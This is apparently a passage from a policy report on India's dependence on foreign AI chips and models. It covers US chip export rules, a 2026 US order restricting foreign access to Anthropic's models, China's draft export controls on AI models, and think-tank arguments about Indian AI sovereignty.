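| Licences under the national allocation | 50,000 in total for 2025–27, or 100,000 with a US–India agreement |
| Special authorisation for an Indian company | 100,000 by 2025, 270,000 by 2026 and 320,000 by 2027 |
| Small orders for less advanced work | 1,700 a year per company |

With the special authorisation, a single Indian company could have installed more than six times the basic national allocation by 2027. The company would have had to meet strict American security standards and avoid Chinese suppliers, and Sahu and Rao thought approval would also require assurances between the two governments. More powerful chips would have used up the limits faster. Sahu and Rao estimated that 100,000 H100s equalled about 43,500 of the newer B200s, so the basic allocation would have covered fewer than 22,000 B200s. In a 2026 paper, Kotasthane wrote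 that the rule would have capped India's imports at 50,000 chips, overlooking both the special authorisation and the adjustment for more powerful chips.

Whether India needed more chips than the limits allowed is disputed. Takshashila's analysis of the repeal held that the limits were far above Indian demand. An executive at an American chip company told Carnegie Endowment researchers in April 2025 that India would soon exceed its cap, which for next-generation chips was only about 17,000. By February 2026 the IndiaAI Mission alone had 38,000 GPUs. If all of them were H100s imported under the national allocation, they would have used three-quarters of it, and India might have bought more than the 50,000 allowed. In October, however, Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* found that India was building compute faster than it could use it, despite subsidised prices. This gives some support to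 Takshashila's failed prediction that companies would underuse the Mission's chips.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, just before it was due to take effect. In its analysis, Takshashila identified a less obvious risk that India had avoided, that multinational companies would move advanced work and skilled staff from India to first-tier countries, where they would not have to worry about chip shortages. It also advised the Indian government to reconsider buying GPUs itself, since Indian companies could again buy all they needed. That advice relied heavily on a policy change that a later administration could reverse.

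### Pax Silica, software and Indian chips

In February 2026, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Kotasthane wants New Delhi to use its membership to negotiate guaranteed cloud compute and access to models on predictable terms. He warns that membership does not in itself entitle India to a set number of chips or a set price. Membership also does not seem to require an exclusive commitment. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and a rival Chinese coalition, according to Geo News' *Choosing sides in the AI race* (2026).

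His second recommendation is to reduce India's reliance on Nvidia's CUDA. He wants the IndiaAI Mission to fund open-source software that sits between the chips and PyTorch, a framework many developers use to write their models. Developers could then switch to another company's chips with less rewriting. This would cost little compared with a chip factory, but it would reduce India's dependence on Nvidia more than its dependence on the United States, because Nvidia's main competitors are also American and Kotasthane rules out Huawei's chips on security grounds. He also recommends using a mix of American, Chinese and Indian models, with Indian control over the systems used in defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure.

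Only Indian chips would reduce India's dependence on Washington much further, and they are a long way off. Takshashila's analysis of India's semiconductor industry and Kotasthane's paper describe similar strengths and weaknesses. Nearly all of the world's 25 largest chip design companies have a design centre in India, so the country has plenty of skilled engineers, but foreign companies own most of the designs they produce. When the government launched its incentive scheme for chip design, it estimated that domestic design companies had combined revenue of less than ₹1.5 billion a year. India has eight chip assembly and testing plants and one commercial chip factory under construction.

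*When the Chips Are Down* distinguishes having access to a technology from owning the ability to produce it, and India has much more of the first. Kotasthane wants the IndiaAI Mission and the India Semiconductor Mission, the government's chip programme, to give more support to Indian companies designing AI chips. Sahu and Rao suggest building on RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor follows. In its analysis of the repeal, Takshashila doubts that India can develop an advanced chip industry quickly, because the country relies on foreign software and machinery. The IT minister, however, had spoken of an Indian GPU by 2029.

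Sharma and Prasad, in *In the face of Washington’s tech shenanigans, New Delhi should choose collaboration*, think India's experience of denial is a reason to work more with foreign partners while it still can, though Goswami's history could be read as an argument for self-sufficiency. Carnegie Endowment researchers also prefer building leverage at particular bottlenecks to attempting full self-sufficiency. Full self-sufficiency is less realistic, since an Indian GPU would still need foreign design tools and probably a foreign factory.

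### The case for siding with Washington

China has nuclear weapons, arms Pakistan and disputes its border with India, where its troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in 2020. If American chip controls slow China's military use of AI, India becomes more secure while American companies bear much of the cost in lost sales. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that hostile countries were already using AI, including American AI, for cyberattacks and mass surveillance. India is a more likely target of Chinese cyberattacks than most countries.

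Takshashila's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) recounts how the Soviet Union got around Western controls to buy nine machines for about $17 million. It used them to carve smoother submarine propellers, and the distance at which the US Navy could detect its submarines fell from a hundred miles to about five. The Pentagon estimated it would need $30 billion to compensate. Goswami treats this as a lesson in the weakness of technology denial, but it also shows how valuable the controls had been before the Soviet Union evaded them.

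The controls' poor record can also be a reason to tighten them. Washington tightened its limits in stages, and Nvidia twice designed weaker chips that it could still sell to China. On this view, Washington's mistake was to give China time to adapt between restrictions. The United States still had a lead to protect in 2025, when Chinese chips were one or two generations behind Nvidia's, according to the Takshashila Institution's analysis of the repeal.

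Kotasthane's paper doesn't adequately answer this case. Kotasthane notes that both the United States and China have used cyber weapons, but it matters more to India which of them is more likely to attack it. Of the three things by which Takshashila judges a policy, the paper covers prosperity and freedom of choice at length but never estimates what a slower Chinese military would be worth to India. Kotasthane could reply that many military uses of AI do not need the newest chips, and that an army can claim scarce compute before commercial labs do. The controls might then hurt the companies that give India open models more than the Chinese forces on its border. But Kotasthane would need evidence about Chinese military computing to establish this.

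The practical disagreement is smaller than the rhetoric suggests. Kotasthane already wants India to rely on American chips, refuse Chinese ones and bargain within an American-led group. The Indian defence magazine DefStrat goes further and argues that India should not hedge evenly between the two powers. It wants India to concentrate on robots and manufacturing that the West needs, and trade them for advanced chips and guaranteed access to the best closed models. Both strategies depend on Washington keeping its side of a bargain.

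### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could avoid some of the controls by renting American chips in other countries, and in 2025 Takshashila had already pointed to a surge in Malaysian imports of computing equipment. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to stop this with a rule that aims to control remote access in line with physical shipments (BIS, 2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes.

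The rule is relevant to Kotasthane's claim that denying chips no longer denies AI. Chinese companies were reportedly the main clients of the Malaysian data centres, according to the Takshashila Institution's analysis of the repeal, so some of China's progress under the controls may have depended on rented American chips. If Chinese labs keep up their pace without those chips, his claim will look much stronger. If they slow down, India will get fewer open models. That would undermine his assumption that India gets Chinese models whatever Washington does, but support his warning that effective controls would leave India with fewer alternatives.

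The rule's effect on India's own chip supply so far supports the case for siding with Washington. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that chips would be diverted to China. India is not one of the five, so it may become more attractive than its Southeast Asian competitors as a place to build data centres. The advantage is limited because American companies operating in those five countries can qualify for an exclusion.

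Singapore's inclusion is a warning for India, however, because Singapore was among the first countries to sign the Pax Silica declaration, in December 2025. Affected countries also had little time to prepare, since the bureau filed the rule for public inspection on November 16 and it took effect three days later. Indian data centres with Chinese customers must comply as well. India therefore has good reason to seek the specific commitments on compute that Kotasthane recommends, and to ask for a notice period before any new restriction applies to it.

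## Relying on foreign AI models

Five months before the remote-access rule, the US government showed how quickly it could cut foreigners off from American AI. On June 12, 2026, citing national security, it ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models, which Anthropic had announced only three days earlier. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners "inside or outside the United States", and Fortune (2026) noted that this included Anthropic's foreign employees. To ensure it complied, Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

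According to The Crossbill, the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday, nearly three in the morning in India, so Indian customers had no time to prepare. The timing was also awkward for the Indian government. Earlier that month, NDTV Profit had reported that India was among a select group of countries with access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model. The Wire recalled that Goswami and colleagues had urged New Delhi to ask for that access. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, so India should have kept its access to Mythos Preview.

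Access returned in stages. On June 26, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'* (Seth, 2026) reported that, according to the Indian government, the US had pledged continued access to AI. In July, the consultant Jaspreet Bindra still objected to case-by-case approvals in Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (2026). Bindra wanted published tiers of eligibility so that access would not become a bargaining chip. By November, Anthropic was offering a successor, Fable 5.2, for general use, while organisations had to apply for Mythos 5.2, according to "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2".

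Financial Express reported that Indian companies were increasingly evaluating GLM-5.2 and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models that can run on Indian servers, as alternatives to American models. A Hindustan Times opinion article, *Let’s make China work for us, securely* (2026), argued that such a model could leave India more sovereign than an American one, despite India's tensions with China. A bank that uses Claude or ChatGPT sends every query to a company under American jurisdiction, but it could download Qwen and run it without sending anything to China.

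In *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won't Last*, Takshashila's Kotasthane (2026) points out that users can download a Chinese open-weight model without dealing with a Chinese company. However, he does not expect the supply of these models to last.

### Why China gives its models away

Training a leading open-weight model costs around $200 million, and a company can't charge for a file anyone may download. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) offer five explanations for why Chinese companies release such models anyway.

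Chinese labs spend less than American ones. Some use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and American companies and officials have accused several labs of doing this covertly and on a large scale. Chinese labs also build on each other's published models and favour designs that activate only part of the model for each query. The paper cites DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for training its R1 model, but this is far below the paper's own estimate of $200 million, so R1 is a poor guide to what a leading model costs in 2026.

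The authors think national prestige also made Beijing slower to restrict the models. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 had shown other countries that they did not have to rely on American AI. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping announced an AI cooperation body of 29 countries and offered developing countries 5,000 training places.

Two explanations for why Chinese companies release free models are commercial. A free model that is good enough for most businesses limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, which leaves them less to spend on research. Free models also help sell other Chinese products. Developers who build on Alibaba's Qwen often rent Alibaba's cloud, whose revenue grew 34% in a year. More AI use abroad also increases demand for Chinese solar panels and electrical equipment.

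The last explanation is that China can afford the losses. Capital controls keep household savings in state-dominated banks, so the government has plenty of cheap money to direct towards AI. Provinces cover 20 to 50% of the cloud costs of training some models. Companies then overinvest and fight a price war, as they did in solar panels and electric cars.

These explanations partly conflict. If training is cheap, companies don't need the state's help, but the explanation based on cheap capital only works if they do. If a price war drives the releases, Beijing need not have planned them for prestige. Kotasthane and colleagues answer that distillation may cut costs without making subsidies irrelevant, and that Beijing may be exploiting a trend it did not start. They reject a sixth explanation, that Chinese labs publish weights because American controls leave them too few chips to serve customers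 themselves. Alibaba has the most computing power of any Chinese company and also releases the most open models.

The paper concludes that the strategy is durable because it could survive the failure of any one reason. But it doesn't consider how strong each reason is, and one serious security worry could outweigh all five. Companies may also lose interest in openness before Beijing does. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, said in March 2024 that releasing a leading model openly would very likely be irrational and that only laggards did it. Moonshot later released its own models, but its Kimi K3 now comes close to Fable 5 on important coding tests, so by Yang's reasoning the company has less and less reason to release its next model openly.

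### Three thresholds for closing up

Kotasthane and colleagues argue that Beijing would have to see three changes, roughly in order, before restricting its best models made sense.

| Threshold | What has to happen | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | Hundreds of labs shrink to five to eight large companies, few enough for Beijing to coordinate | Under way |
| Lock-in | Foreign developers rely so heavily on Chinese cloud services that leaving is expensive | Early, with 12 to 18 months to go |
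| Saturation | Other countries' open models keep American prices down without China's help | Not reached |

If Beijing acted before lock-in, developers would move to other open models and Alibaba would lose cloud customers. Developers who were already locked in might keep using the models and pay for them. American chip controls could make lock-in happen sooner, because costlier chips push weaker Chinese labs out of business and speed up consolidation.

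The paper predicted that Beijing would begin with partial restrictions, most likely in late 2028. Beijing might delay open releases by six months, require licences for the largest models, withhold the tools that let a model act as an agent, or favour friendly countries. Two weeks before the paper came out, Kotasthane had predicted export controls on the best open-weight models before January 1, 2028. The paper does not explain why its date is later.

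### What China proposed in October

China acted sooner than either forecast suggested. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes and translates the official text. The draft would restrict models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, models with at least two trillion parameters, and any model that ranks in the global top ten on public tests when its developer exports it. It would also restrict some advanced agents, chip designs and the technology for very large computing clusters.

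The treatment depends on how a foreign user gets the model.

| What a Chinese company supplies abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A restricted model through an app, website or programming interface (API) | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version running on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| A new open release of a restricted model | Licence, possibly automatic |
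| A restricted model installed on servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic on the developer's own cloud |
| A service using a model trained on China's "core data" | Ban |

For India, the draft is nearly the opposite of what the Hindustan Times article recommended. It leaves online access unrestricted, although a Chinese company can end that access at any time. Installing a leading model on Indian servers would give India more control, but the draft requires a licence for it.

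The draft was open for comment until November 15, and the ministry had published no final version by October 28. But the requirement that companies register before exporting any technology on the list took effect at once. It did not immediately stop open releases. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account linked to Chinese state television said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

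The draft counts against the three thresholds. It appeared two years before the date the paper gave, when one threshold was in progress and the other two were some way off by the paper's own account. The paper had also cited a warning sign, a July report in the Financial Times that Chinese regulators were asking companies whether foreigners should still be able to download model weights. Kotasthane's July prediction looks better. He named licences and limits on parameter counts as possible forms of restriction, and a draft with both appeared within three months, but he will be right only if Beijing adopts it before 2028.

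The paper was more accurate about the form of the restrictions. It said Beijing would probably control the most capable models but leave smaller ones and paid online services alone, which is nearly what the draft does. Its comparison with solar power also holds up. The paper noted that China never restricted exports of solar panels, because its companies profit when foreigners install them. The October draft would control 12 solar technologies, such as know-how that could help rivals, but would not stop panel sales. In AI, too, Beijing would allow sales of the service but control transfers of the technology.

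The analysis probably went wrong by treating the creation of a licensing power and its use as the same step. The thresholds describe when China would lose little by refusing licences, but a government can set up a licensing system long before that. In August, Webster (2026) had noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi praised openness but also demanded security and control, and argued that Beijing had not settled the balance between them. The thresholds could still help predict when Beijing will start refusing licences.

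Takshashila's researchers responded to the draft quickly. In the Indian Express, Reddy called it "a switch, not a wall", which fits a system that approves most releases but could stop approving them. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) likewise argued that Beijing was showing it could cut off the supply but was not doing so. Goswami titled one blog post "You cannot embargo a download" and, in another post in November, advised readers to ignore the list and watch the registration requirement. This advice is sensible because the list may change, while Beijing already learns through registration who plans to release what. A longer wait or a rejected registration would be an early sign of trouble for Indian users.

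### The sovereignty India can afford

Takshashila argues that India can't afford to build AI models that match the best, even if Washington can switch off American models and Beijing can hold back new Chinese ones. The IndiaAI Mission has about $1.2 billion for five years, or $240 million a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $91 billion on capital investment in 2025, roughly 380 times that annual amount, and expected to spend almost double that the next year. The institution's *Not The AI Sovereignty We Want, But The One We Can Get*, written after the New Delhi summit, defines sovereignty as having resilient technology and choosing it according to India's national interest, rather than building everything at home.

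The ratio overstates the difficulty because Alphabet's spending also pays for search, video and the cloud services it rents out. A better comparison is the $200 million that Takshashila's August paper gives for training a leading open-weight model, which one year of the Mission's budget would cover. India could not necessarily produce such a model for that price, because the final training run is a minority of what a lab spends on research computing, according to the study the paper cites. The Mission also has many other things to pay for. Still, the obstacle seems to be more a shortage of experienced researchers and a hard choice about priorities than a 380-to-one gap.

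The article recommends concentrating on farming, health and education, where many people need help but can't pay much, so the leading AI companies have little reason to serve them. Its main example is an app for identifying crop pests. A farmer photographs a damaged leaf, and a specialised model trained on local crops, soils and diseases identifies the pest. A small language model then explains the remedy in the farmer's language, aloud if necessary. The app can work without a frontier model, but it needs pictures of Indian pests, and for many applications like this nobody has yet collected the data.

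Takshashila therefore recommends that the government help researchers, specialists and local communities build datasets together, and use its own purchases to create demand for applications. Models and software that the government pays for would be open to any Indian developer, under the slogan "public money, public code". The government would also make existing open models easier to find and install, since developers ignore many good ones from universities. Reddy and Panicker argued for wider adoption again in September 2026, in "Why and How India Should Accelerate AI Diffusion".

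Takshashila was once more ambitious about research. In March 2023, "Rebooting AI in India" proposed a privately funded company, BharatAI, to carry out fundamental research. In the later article, Takshashila favours spending public money on uses of AI and expects other countries to produce the most capable models. It hopes only that several companies in several countries will compete to supply them, "even if none of them is Indian". The comparison with Alphabet concerns the government's budget, so it does not refute the case for a privately funded BharatAI. A research company also need not train the largest models. It could study how to get more from less compute, which the later article describes as a promising path.

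### Indian critics of depending on others

The June order persuaded several prominent Indians that adoption was not enough. Abhay Karandikar, a member of the government's policy think tank NITI Aayog, said India would have to become self-reliant in developing technology, according to PSU Watch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant*. The investor Aakrit Vaish told TechCrunch that the order "completely changes things" and should alter how Indians think about sovereign AI.

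The order exposes a weakness in Takshashila's definition. The sovereignty article counts using an American frontier model as one legitimate way for India to be sovereign, if India has chosen it, but about three months later India's choice made no difference. The article also accepts that open models will lag behind the best and considers this fine for most purposes, yet it says that early movers' advantages compound. If they do, a country that is always some months behind could lose ground even though each of its applications works well.

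But a home-built frontier model would reduce this dependence less than its supporters hope. Indian developers would still train it on American chips, so Washington could hold them back by restricting chip supplies. Building it would also take years, and if it lagged far behind foreign models, Indian companies would be tempted to keep using those.

Sridhar Vembu, who co-founded the Indian software company Zoho, takes a position between the two. In *US AI Export Curbs Show Tech Is the Ultimate Weapon* (2026), Vembu declares globalisation dead and calls for self-reliance, but wants Indian organisations to achieve it with smaller open-source models and inexpensive research. In practice, this is close to what Takshashila proposes. Building and adopting also overlap, because someone in India has to train the pest model, adapt the language model and test both, and a more ambitious Indian lab would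 need to hire the same people who can do that well.

### How long a downloaded model stays useful

A downloaded model is safe from the kind of order that Anthropic received. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them. China's draft also does not cover anything already public. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well over the draft's limit, but Moonshot published its weights on July 27, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Indian users can therefore keep K3 whatever Beijing decides, though they might need a Chinese licence to get its successor.

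Keeping a copy of a model is easier than running it. At one byte per parameter, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, so just loading it would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100s. A ministry or large bank could manage that, but a start-up would probably rent access to a copy run by someone else. India's backup for American models therefore depends on American chips, though chips already in India are harder to withdraw than an online service.

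Users also have to trust the models they download. Kotasthane says that Chinese models answer questions about the Tiananmen Square protests once they run outside Chinese servers. But Matthan (2025) writes in *Act now to secure India’s access to the latest AI models* that the American company Perplexity had to retrain DeepSeek's model to remove its bias about China. Open weights made the retraining possible, though someone had to know what to look for. A bias about Indian border disputes, or a hidden flaw in the code a model writes, might be harder to notice.

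The larger problem is that downloaded models become outdated. Estimates in 2026 put Chinese models about six to nine months behind the American frontier. Kotasthane and colleagues consider a case in which other countries' open models need 12 to 18 months to match the ones Beijing withholds. If Washington and Beijing both restricted access during that time, India's best downloaded model could end up roughly two years behind. They are confident that other labs would step in, because Chinese companies have shown that releasing open models works as a strategy. But they also report that open models from Meta, Google and Nvidia trail the Chinese ones, so the longer delay is a real possibility.

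A two-year lag would matter little to the farmer with the pest app, whose small model might run on a phone and fall outside the Chinese controls, but it would matter a great deal to the people who protect India's power grid. In April 2026 Mythos passed most of the expert-level hacking challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. An engineer checking the grid's software with a two-year-old model would miss flaws that an attacker with a current model could find overnight.
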